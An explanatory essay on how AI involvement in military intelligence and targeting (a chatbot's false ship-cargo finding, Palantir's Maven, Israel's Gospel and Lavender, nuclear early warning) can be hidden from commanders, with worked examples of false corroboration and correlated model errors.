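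None of this shows that the analyst lacked training or broke a rule. The GAO surveyed officials building ten AI weapons and tools, and did not study how analysts use chatbots. Its findings do suggest that the department has few people to teach three million others when to disclose that they used a chatbot.

### Would a human have made the same mistake?

One can read the incident as a failure of checking in which AI was incidental. The analyst issued a finding without verifying it, and a careless colleague, an unreliable website or the analyst's own misreading of the manifest could have led to the same false report. The Maritime Executive notes that companies which adopt AI insist that the person who delivers a piece of work is accountable for it, whatever software they used.

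People can be wrong about threats without any help from AI. In 1993, American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.

If the problem was inadequate checking, the remedy is to check more carefully. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made this argument in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He said that because language models remain prone to hallucination, analysts must keep to the traditional practice of comparing information from multiple sources. The newspaper has an obvious interest in an embarrassing American mistake, but the advice is sound.

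This reading is mostly right about the analyst. An analyst who had compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts would have had a good chance of catching the error, and the commander would then have needed no label. The reading is less convincing about the commander, who can't question every report. A commander with five reports and a free hour would do well to spend it on the one whose main finding no person has verified, but has to know which one that is, and holding the analyst accountable afterwards doesn't help with that.

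Chatbots may also change how often such errors occur. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. Working through the manifest line by line gives an analyst many chances to notice that something doesn't fit, while a chatbot can supply a finished conclusion before the analyst has read a single line. But a good chatbot could also catch mistakes that a tired analyst would make. No one has published figures comparing false findings in reports written with and without chatbots, so it is unclear whether American intelligence now contains more errors or just errors of a new kind.

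### What disclosure could have changed

A commander would have learned little about the ship report from the label "AI-assisted" alone. A more specific line would have been far more useful, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has compared its answer with the manifest." Officials did find the error once they looked, apparently within the short time left before the operation. With that line, they would have known where to look before any aircraft took off. The US government adopted a rule on warnings about AI in intelligence in 2024, but it is not publicly known whether the rule covered the ship report.

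How much difference the line would have made depends on why officials took a closer look, and retellings of CNN's story differ on this. In Engadget's version, the operation went ahead until officials found out that the report was AI-generated. If that is right, they stopped the operation because they learned about the AI, and they learned dangerously late. In Perfil's version, officials went back to the original data, saw that it didn't support the identification of the cargo, and learned about the chatbot while they were checking. In that case, ordinary checking stopped the operation, and disclosure would mainly have saved some flying hours. The facts that CNN published fit both versions.

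Disclosure might have helped most earlier, while the analyst was writing the report. To write that no analyst had checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, the analyst would have had to notice the omission, and many people would then open the manifest. A form with a field for who verified the main finding, and against what, could have this effect even if no commander ever read the answer. People could also come to fill it in without thinking.

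A label would not have corrected the identification of the cargo, and an analyst who had used a forbidden chatbot would probably have left it off. If the chatbot had been right, the label would have led officials to spend time on the manifest while a ship with real nuclear components sailed on. A few hours of checking matters little with a freighter, which takes days to reach port. If the report had been about a missile about to launch, there might have been no time to check anything.

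## AI built into targeting and command software

The analyst in the Chinese ship case chose to ask a chatbot and could have said so in the report. Staff on a modern targeting platform do not choose whether to use AI, because it is built into the software. Nobody conceals this, and defence officials praise the AI in public. But a commander who knows that the platform uses AI may not know whether a given symbol on the map came from a model, an analyst or an old database.

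The best-documented platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people now use the system.

### How the Maven Smart System works

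Maven starts by pulling in data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the number has grown since. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Maven also cross-references the military's databases with open sources such as social media, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

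All of this appears on a single map. Staff used to gather it from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts, which Project Maven's founding director said took 97 percent of their time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It is also spreading beyond targeting into logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

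According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, when a user selects a target, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or other platform should attack it and with which munition. The user can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result in the same interface.

Users can also type questions in plain English for a language model to answer. Until some time in 2026, that model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Other tools let users analyse documents they upload or build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, has said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

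The United States used this kind of software in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The use of AI was therefore public knowledge, but *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well it worked.

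Accounts also differ on how much Claude did. Defense One describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that coordinates other parts of Maven and doesn't itself recommend targets. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that CNN's sources said tools like Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

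These accounts may all be true, because an interface can determine much of what gets selected. If an officer types "show me the launchers near the coast", the answer depends on which records the model treats as launchers and how far inland it counts as near the coast. The Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it used Claude when George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) appeared in March, and it doesn't seem to have done so since.

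### What a user can recognise as machine-made

Most public knowledge of Maven's screens comes from demonstrations by Palantir and the Pentagon, which presumably show the system at its best. They suggest that users can immediately recognise some outputs as machine-made but have no way to tell with others.

| On the screen | Likely origin | Can the user tell that AI made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow box on live video | Computer vision | Yes |
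| Blue outline of a no-strike zone | Probably a list that people maintain | Not public |
| Target entry on the map | A detection, a database entry or both | Not public |
| Ranked aircraft and munitions | Recommendation algorithm | Yes, if the tool's name is on the screen |
| Answer to a typed question | Language model | Yes, but perhaps not which model or which records |
| The same answer in a briefing | Language model | Only if someone says so |
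| An image that no model flagged | Nothing appears | No |

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) collects descriptions in which yellow marks potential targets and blue marks no-strike zones. The colours thus show what an object is supposed to be, but not who or what identified it. Public sources don't show which colour a target gets when an analyst spots it by eye, or whether a detection keeps any sign of its origin once an analyst has confirmed it. They also don't show whether a commander sees the same screen as the analyst or a simpler one.

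NGA also feeds Maven's detections into multiple other platforms, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. An officer using one of those platforms will see a yellow box only if the platform's designers chose to display one.

### Selection: what the software never shows

In a hypothetical example, software searches images of 1,000 sites for missile launchers and chooses which images analysts open. Forty of the sites have a launcher, and the software misses 20 percent of them, so it finds 32 and misses 8. It also flags 18 harmless sites, so analysts see 50 sites in all, but not the 8 with launchers that the software missed.

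| | Shown to analysts | Not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No launcher | 18 | 942 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The analysts check all 50 sites without a mistake, discard the 18 harmless ones and report 32 launchers. If the commander asks how many of these a person has checked, the analysts can truthfully answer that all of them were. Eight more launchers are among the 950 sites that nobody looked at, and the commander cannot discover them by asking about the 32 that were reported.

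Finding the launchers the software missed takes effort. If analysts opened 100 of the 950 unflagged sites at random, they would have about a 41 percent chance of finding no launcher, and might then conclude that the software had missed nothing. They could instead lower the confidence threshold at which the software flags a site. The software would then miss fewer launchers but flag more harmless sites for the analysts to check.

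The threshold matters even more when software scores people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that a high threshold reduces the risk of mistaking civilians for militants, while a low one could make a bombing campaign effectively indiscriminate. Whoever sets the threshold makes part of the targeting decision before a commander sees any names.

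Failing to detect civilians can also remove a reason not to strike. The Israeli army estimates how many civilians are in an area partly from drone footage and from phones that connect to cell towers, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Both sources could miss a family indoors with dead phone batteries, which would make a strike look less dangerous to civilians than it is.

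Armies had to choose which images to review long before they used AI. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded footage that nobody watched. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. In the launcher example, analysts with time to check only 50 sites would find about two launchers if they chose the sites at random, compared with 32 if they used the software.

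But everyone knew that nobody had watched the drone footage. A map looks complete once software has searched it, so a commander may assume that an empty stretch of coast is safe. A note that analysts had seen only 50 of 1,000 sites, with an estimate of the miss rate, would correct that impression. NGA states that Maven's models now meet or exceed human performance in detecting and classifying objects, but it doesn't give their miss rates in that statement. Even a model that misses no more launchers than a person would can leave some undiscovered if nobody checks the remaining sites.

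Ranking works in much the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Three weeks into the Iran war, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. At that pace, only 1 to 2 percent of Maven's recommendations could lead to strikes if it ran at full capacity around the clock. The actual number of recommendations in the war isn't public, but with a surplus anywhere near that large, their order would matter a great deal.

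### Blending: when everything looks the same

Blending can hide the source of information that people do see. When staff carried printouts from one terminal to another, they knew which terminal each piece of information had come from. A single map spares them from carrying printouts, but they lose that clue unless the designers put it back.

Knowing whether a symbol came from a machine detection or a human entry is useful because the two go wrong in different ways. A model may mistake a bus for a launcher in a new image. An analyst's database entry may have been right when it was made but wrong years later, as apparently happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An officer can check a detection by looking at the image again, but needs a newer image to check an old entry. If the two symbols look identical, the officer doesn't know which check to make.

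The most direct public evidence that commanders received intelligence blending human and AI findings comes from the Washington Post's December 2024 investigation and concerns Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. One former senior military official said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether human analysts or AI systems had produced a finding, which made it hard to evaluate. An analyst could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it, but the daily reports on potential targets did not show senior commanders where a finding came from. "Everything was treated as the same," said another former senior official, who doubted that even the person preparing the report knew the difference.

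The newspaper's sources are anonymous former officials, and some may have had grudges because the unit's turn towards AI had divided its leaders. The investigation also doesn't specify exactly when the practice began or whether it continues. Still, the claim is specific, and it describes hidden AI involvement in almost exactly the sense used here. The analyst could reach the information about origins with a double-click, but the report format didn't include it.

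An internal audit found that some of the unit's AI systems for Arabic failed to interpret key slang words correctly. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish the two uses. A senior commander who had read the audit would have wanted to treat machine-processed conversations with more caution, but would have needed to know which reports relied on them.

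Accounts of the Iran war seem to contain no similar testimony about American commanders. Lyngaas writes that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it, but the published reporting doesn't establish how often they do. Letting everyone double-click to open the sources, as the analyst can, would help if they had time to do it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At about 14 seconds per strike, the planner can hardly open the sources behind each one, although other people also review the strikes.

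An intelligence product made entirely by machine is easier to evaluate than one that mixes human and machine work, as long as readers know a machine made it. NGA planned to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted. A commander can decide how far to trust such a product as a whole, but would have to judge a mixed product line by line without knowing which lines a machine wrote.

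### What officers were told about Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, that show how people in one chain can know different things. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants and produces lists of names. Most of the public information comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and the Washington Post, which both relied largely on anonymous insiders. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the reports up to September 2024 and caution that they could not verify them independently.

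The analysts clearly knew about the AI, since their job was to vet its recommendations. According to the Post, vetting took between three minutes and five hours per target. If a recommendation passed, a senior officer added it to the target bank, the army's store of approved targets.

The officers who approved targets from Lavender's lists also knew that an AI system had produced the names. According to +972, intelligence staff checked a sample of the names by hand for the first two weeks of the war, found the system 90 percent accurate, and stopped checking. After that they treated the list much like an order, and spent about 20 seconds on each name to make sure that the target was male.

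Approving officers knew only Lavender's average accuracy. At 90 percent, roughly 100 names in a list of 1,000 would be wrong, and an officer couldn't tell from that figure which ones. The number of human sources supporting each name would have been more informative. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The Post's sources said the army cut this to one at the start of the war, and that soldiers in Gaza sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. The reports don't say whether the approval form showed which names had two sources, one or none. If it didn't, the officer knew that AI was involved but not how much the case against each person depended on it.

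The army disputes this account. In June 2024 it said that Gospel and Lavender are "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. An Israeli intelligence official also told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from such systems. The army argues that the tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

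The two accounts conflict on how carefully people checked Gospel's recommendations, but less on what senior commanders were told. An officer can approve a recommendation knowing that Gospel produced it, and a general can then read about the target in a daily report that doesn't mention Gospel. In its published replies, the army doesn't address how targets are reported to generals.

Some of the analysts cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues offer an account that could reconcile the others. They think the army intended Lavender as a searchable store of intelligence, but that staff may have used it to validate targets in the Gaza war. If so, an approving officer who knew only the system's name and official purpose would have assumed that an analyst had reached the conclusion and used Lavender as a reference, when in some cases the conclusion came from Lavender with little input from the analyst.

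### Replacement: a new model behind the same screen

Even a commander who has learned exactly how a system behaves may find that knowledge out of date after the system changes. Maven went through a large change in 2026. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Claude still supplied Maven's plain-language features in early April, according to Newsmax. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar told CBS on 11 October, "It's already been replaced."

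The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build AI applications choose which model to use, so two officers in the same headquarters could put the same question to different models without knowing it.

The press had covered the dispute for months, so the replacement was hardly a secret. But public sources don't give the date on which Maven's users lost Claude, or show whether those users were notified or whether the screen names the model. An officer could have followed the coverage and still not known which company's model wrote a particular summary.

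Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* points out that he was speaking as a military contractor. His statement could mean only that nothing stopped working, and it doesn't show that the new models make the same mistakes as the old one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the various models "all have different strengths", in which case they probably have different weaknesses too.

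A more accurate model can still let more errors reach the commander if its weaknesses differ from those of the model it replaces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an old model mistranslates 10 messages in 100, nearly all of them in one dialect. The analysts have learned to recheck that dialect and catch 9 of the 10, so one error gets through. The new model mistranslates only 5 in 100, but its errors are spread across all dialects. The analysts keep rechecking the same dialect and catch 1 of the 5, so four errors get through.

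Wood's comparison of the user to a dog handler is also weak here, because Maven's users may not notice a new model the way a handler would notice a new dog. This applies to Maven's image-recognition algorithms as well as its language models. Project Maven planned from the beginning to retrain those algorithms constantly on better data, so the yellow boxes that an analyst learned to trust in spring may come from a different version by autumn.

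None of this is a reason to keep old models, since retraining can correct serious errors and a department that depends on one supplier is in a weak position when the two have a dispute. Michael complained that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it never would be again, which probably means more frequent replacements. Users would need to know about each replacement and, ideally, which kinds of error had become more or less common. Palantir could announce a replacement in a line of text on the screen. Finding out how the errors had changed would require somebody to test the old and new models on the same military material, and no such comparison seems to be public.

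### The people who connect the parts

Often, neither the developer who trained a model nor the officer who uses it decides whether a map symbol shows its origin, whether the commander's screen includes the analyst's double-click, or whether users hear about a new model. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls the people in between who make these decisions "integrators" and argues that governments and researchers neglect them. The paper is about AI that helps political and military leaders decide whether to go to war, rather than which targets to strike once a war has begun.

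They argue that developers understand the model but often know little about politics or military operations, while leaders usually understand those but not the model. Integrators fit the model into an existing organisation and have to explain each group to the other. Nobody notices this work when it goes well, and when something goes wrong, people blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook mistakes in the integration.

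Müller and colleagues illustrate this with Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. The mathematics of cryptography can be very robust, but in 1942 Japanese forces kept reusing the codeword AF for a location. American codebreakers suspected that it meant Midway and broadcast a false message about a water shortage there. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the guess. An integrator would have been responsible for training the codes' users better, which might have prevented this.

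Integrators may see a problem but be unable to fix it. Some are temporary contractors, and their users may be ministers or generals who can overrule or dismiss them, so integrators have reason to keep quiet. Because the system has so few users, integrators also have few chances to test it, and after a decision to go to war, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, required discussions with users, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, and thorough documentation.

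This is a conceptual argument rather than a finding. The paper identifies no case in which poor integration of AI misled a government, and its ratings of what developers, integrators and users each understand rest on the researchers' own experience. The researchers recognise that part of the argument applies less well to targeting. Armies rehearse strikes and carry out thousands of them, and they can often find out afterwards whether a building contained a launcher, though they can't so easily find out about launchers that their software never showed them.

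The point about overlooked design choices applies much better here. Reporters have covered Palantir's contracts and its quarrel with Anthropic far more than what happens to a yellow box after an analyst confirms it. Users may not ask about this either. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 US military trial in which users of a planning tool kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer, more complicated method. A commander with 300 symbols on a map may likewise prefer them without notes about their origins, and an integrator who wants to please the customer will leave the notes out.

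## How signs of AI use are lost as information moves up the chain

Even if an analyst notes which model flagged a vessel, that note can disappear on the way to the commander without anyone trying to hide it. People at each level shorten reports for the level above, and details about how analysts reached a finding are among the easiest to cut.

A commander may then mistake several reports based on one AI output for independent pieces of evidence. This false corroboration can make a threat seem more likely than it is.

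### How a finding loses its origin

Suppose the detection model in the missile-boat case gives "missile boat" a score of 71 percent and "fishing vessel" 24 percent. People might then pass the finding up the chain as follows, each making a fairly reasonable edit.

| Product | Wording | What its reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Missile boat 71%, fishing vessel 24% | |
| Analyst's note | "Possible missile boat. Model detection, footage agrees." | The fishing vessel |
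| Signed report | "Imagery analysis indicates a missile boat." | The model and the word "possible" |
| Database entry | Missile boat, with time and position | The analyst and the footage |
| Ally's report, based on the entry | "Partner reporting places a missile boat in the strait." | That the finding came from imagery |
| Briefing | "Our imagery and an ally both confirm a missile boat." | That both reports started with one detection |

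Editors cut caveats because a summary is shorter and reads better without them. Even careful editors will remove many caveats if enough of them handle the report. If four people edit it in turn and each keeps a given caveat 80 percent of the time, that caveat reaches the commander only 41 percent of the time.

When the intelligence officer signs the report, the officer's name replaces the model's. The signature applies both to what the officer verified and to what the officer only passed on. A second reviewer's signature may add little assurance if the reviewer read only the first officer's report.

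Database entries can mislead analysts for longer than reports can. A reader can call a report's author, but a database entry may record only the type of object, the place and the time. Months later, another analyst, or a language model answering that analyst's question, may find the entry and treat it as established. If the answer is then added to the database, it can look like independent confirmation of the detection it was based on.

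In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University warn about a loop of this kind, in which actions rely on "recursively validated data". The same data systems that informed a decision may also supply the evidence about its effects. For example, if software wrongly identifies a shed as a launcher site and the air force destroys it, the software may record one fewer launcher site. The researchers make this argument without documenting a case.

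The origins of intelligence from allies are even harder to trace. Intelligence services often share a conclusion but not the method behind it, because the method could expose an agent or show what a satellite can see. An ally's report may therefore give no sign that AI was used, and the ally may refuse to answer questions about it. The ally may also use the same software as the country receiving the report. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so an American report and a NATO report may agree partly because similar models produced both.

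### The arithmetic of false corroboration

Suppose 10 percent of the vessels that behave like the one in the strait are hostile. The commander receives two reports that this one is hostile. Such a report is four times as likely if the vessel really is hostile, say 80 percent against 20 percent. For 1,000 vessels of this kind, the numbers come out like this:

| Reports of hostility | Hostile vessels | Harmless vessels | Chance that a vessel is hostile |
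|---|---|---|---|
| None considered yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One report | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Two reports repeating one model output | 80 | 180 | 31% |

One report leaves 180 harmless vessels under suspicion. A second, independent report clears 144 of them, because each has only a one-in-five chance of being falsely flagged again. A report that repeats the first clears none, since it wrongly flags the same vessels.

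Bayes' rule gives the same results in odds. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by 4. One report gives 4 to 9, or 31 percent, and copies of it don't change that. Two independent reports give 16 to 9, or 64 percent. A commander who mistook three copies of one report for independent reports would arrive at 88 percent.

This mistake could easily change a decision. A commander who turns the ships back whenever a vessel is more likely hostile than not would turn back at 64 percent and sail on at 31. It is also dangerous to dismiss two independent reports as copies, because the commander would then estimate 31 percent instead of the correct 64 and might sail towards an attacker.

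Discounting every report that involved AI is therefore a poor solution, because how well reports corroborate each other depends on how much they have in common. Two reports that use the same model on photographs taken from different angles are still partly independent. Analysts who use no AI can also make the same mistake if they study the same blurred photograph. An "AI-assisted" label on both reports wouldn't show the commander how much they share. The commander would need to know which output and which photograph each report relied on, and machine-readable records of origin could provide that information.

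The same problem arises much faster in software that combines sources. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for a system that fuses video, radar, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. If one of the classified reports merely describes the satellite imagery and carries no record of its origin, the system will count the imagery twice, and nobody could catch the error by hand in two seconds.

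### Different models, similar mistakes

A headquarters might try to avoid the problem by asking a second model from another company. This helps if the two models make mistakes on different cases, but recent research suggests that language models often err on the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.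 A headquarters that bought both to get a second opinion would rarely see them disagree when both were wrong.

This measure doesn't quite fit a yes-or-no question such as whether a vessel is hostile, because two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. For such questions, one needs to know how often the models are wrong about the same vessels. A correlation measures this, with 0 meaning their errors are unrelated and 1 meaning they are identical.

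Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. Even a correlation this low has a large effect in a large panel. The usual formula divides the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the correlation, so ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges.

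*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That is much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters, whose errors aren't fully independent either.

To apply these figures to the vessel, we can assume that the second report is a copy of the first in a share of cases equal to the correlation, and independent of it in the rest.

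| Correlation between errors | Chance that the vessel is hostile after two reports |
|---|---|
| 0, independent reports | 64% |
| 0.1 to 0.3, human forecasters | 57% to 46% |
| 0.21, AI judges | 50% |
| 0.77, AI forecasters | 34% |
| 1, copies | 31% |

If two models are as correlated as the forecasting models were, the second model's agreement raises the probability by only about three percentage points. These figures are illustrations, since the researchers tested forecasts and graded answers, and military image recognition may differ. Two systems that use different sensors, such as a camera and a sonar, would probably share fewer mistakes than two chatbots reading the same text.

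Shared training data is a likely cause of the correlation, because language models learn from much of the same public text. Hossain and colleagues point to similar training and evaluation. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead people as well as models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

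The right answer was therefore nearly always available, often from a minority of the models. A briefer who says "most of our models agree" leaves out the minority's answer. Including it would give the commander a disagreement to ask about, though it wouldn't show which answer was right.

Better models may not fix this. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate model judges, including those from different companies. Such models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

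### An old mistake: Curveball

Intelligence agencies made mistakes of this kind long before language models existed. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, two official investigations found that his claim rested on CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made up his account.

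The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 attributed the claim about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and two other people had supplied one each. The assessment also used a fourth source, whom American intelligence had judged a fabricator in May 2002. The agencies had issued a warning about him but hadn't recalled his reports, and by July analysts were using them again.

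Information was lost in ways similar to those in the missile-boat table. The assessment called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought that he was trustworthy. He was a foreign intelligence service's source, and that service wouldn't let the Americans question him. The American office that received his reports saw its job as passing them on. It left the checking to analysts, who could judge whether his story made sense but had no access to him.

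After the invasion, American forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified parts similar to those he had described. A CIA assessment then presented the trailers as probable weapons plants. The discovery seemed to confirm Curveball's account, but the evidence for it came partly from Curveball himself. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

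Some people in the CIA had growing doubts about Curveball, but nobody had told Powell about those doubts or about the fabricator. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, has said he didn't know before the speech that a likely fabricator had supplied some of its material, though others remember the events differently.

This kind of failure can happen without AI, but AI can spread it much further. Curveball could mislead people only about things he claimed to have seen. One translation model may process intercepted messages about ships, missiles and troop movements, so a flaw in it could affect reports that seem unrelated. AI may also make copied reports harder to spot, because analysts sometimes recognise them by their wording and a language model can word every copy differently.

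The agencies knew that Curveball was a source, so anyone who doubted him knew which reports to doubt. If a report doesn't mention the model behind it, readers who are warned about the model won't know to doubt that report. However, a headquarters that has kept the model can test it by running it again on messages whose meaning is already known, while Curveball's readers had no comparable way to test him.

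### AI before a nuclear decision

False corroboration is most dangerous when the threat is very unlikely and the evidence looks very strong, as with a warning of nuclear attack. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, and each of two sensor reports is 100 times more likely if the attack is real than if it is not. Two independent reports raise the chance to 50 percent, but if the second would repeat any error in the first, the two together raise it only to about 1 percent. Treating the reports as independent therefore overstates the danger by a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of two in the strait.

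American early warning has traditionally relied on two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radar, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. That protection would weaken if one AI system interpreted the data from both and passed on two reports.

Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that militaries had built AI into parts of nuclear command systems, mainly early warning and signals processing. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

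*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), by Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, describes nuclear AI as a lower priority for the Pentagon at present than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. AI used in intelligence analysis can still influence a nuclear decision. A president who receives a missile warning will also want to know whether the other country has been preparing for war, and an intelligence unit outside the nuclear command system may have used AI to answer that.

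AI has good uses in missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also recognise faulty sensors, and technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi is more doubtful that AI can tell whether a launch is a genuine threat, since that depends on political and military context. AI assessments could then influence decisions without conveying important uncertainties.

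Governments have mostly made promises about the decision itself. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording nuclear-armed states have used, which differs in ways that matter here. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India restated its position in October.

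| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warnings and assessments? |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes, if they are "critical" |
| US and China, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US law for fiscal year 2025 | "Execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| US report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
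| India, October 2026 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |

The word "informing" extends the pledge to the work that precedes a decision, but it is unclear what the pledge requires there. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons for which an operator must select and authorise targets, so it is no guide to how a person stays in the loop while informing a president. An officer who reads out an AI-written assessment might satisfy the pledge, even if neither the officer nor the president knew that AI had written it.

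The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution, goes further by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. But it doesn't ask states to tell decision-makers which warnings involved AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The US, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, though all four have endorsed human control elsewhere. In its *Explanation of vote* on a companion resolution, the United States objected to any UN effort to control AI.

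The newest and vaguest understanding came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Bessent's account doesn't mention AI that helps people make decisions.

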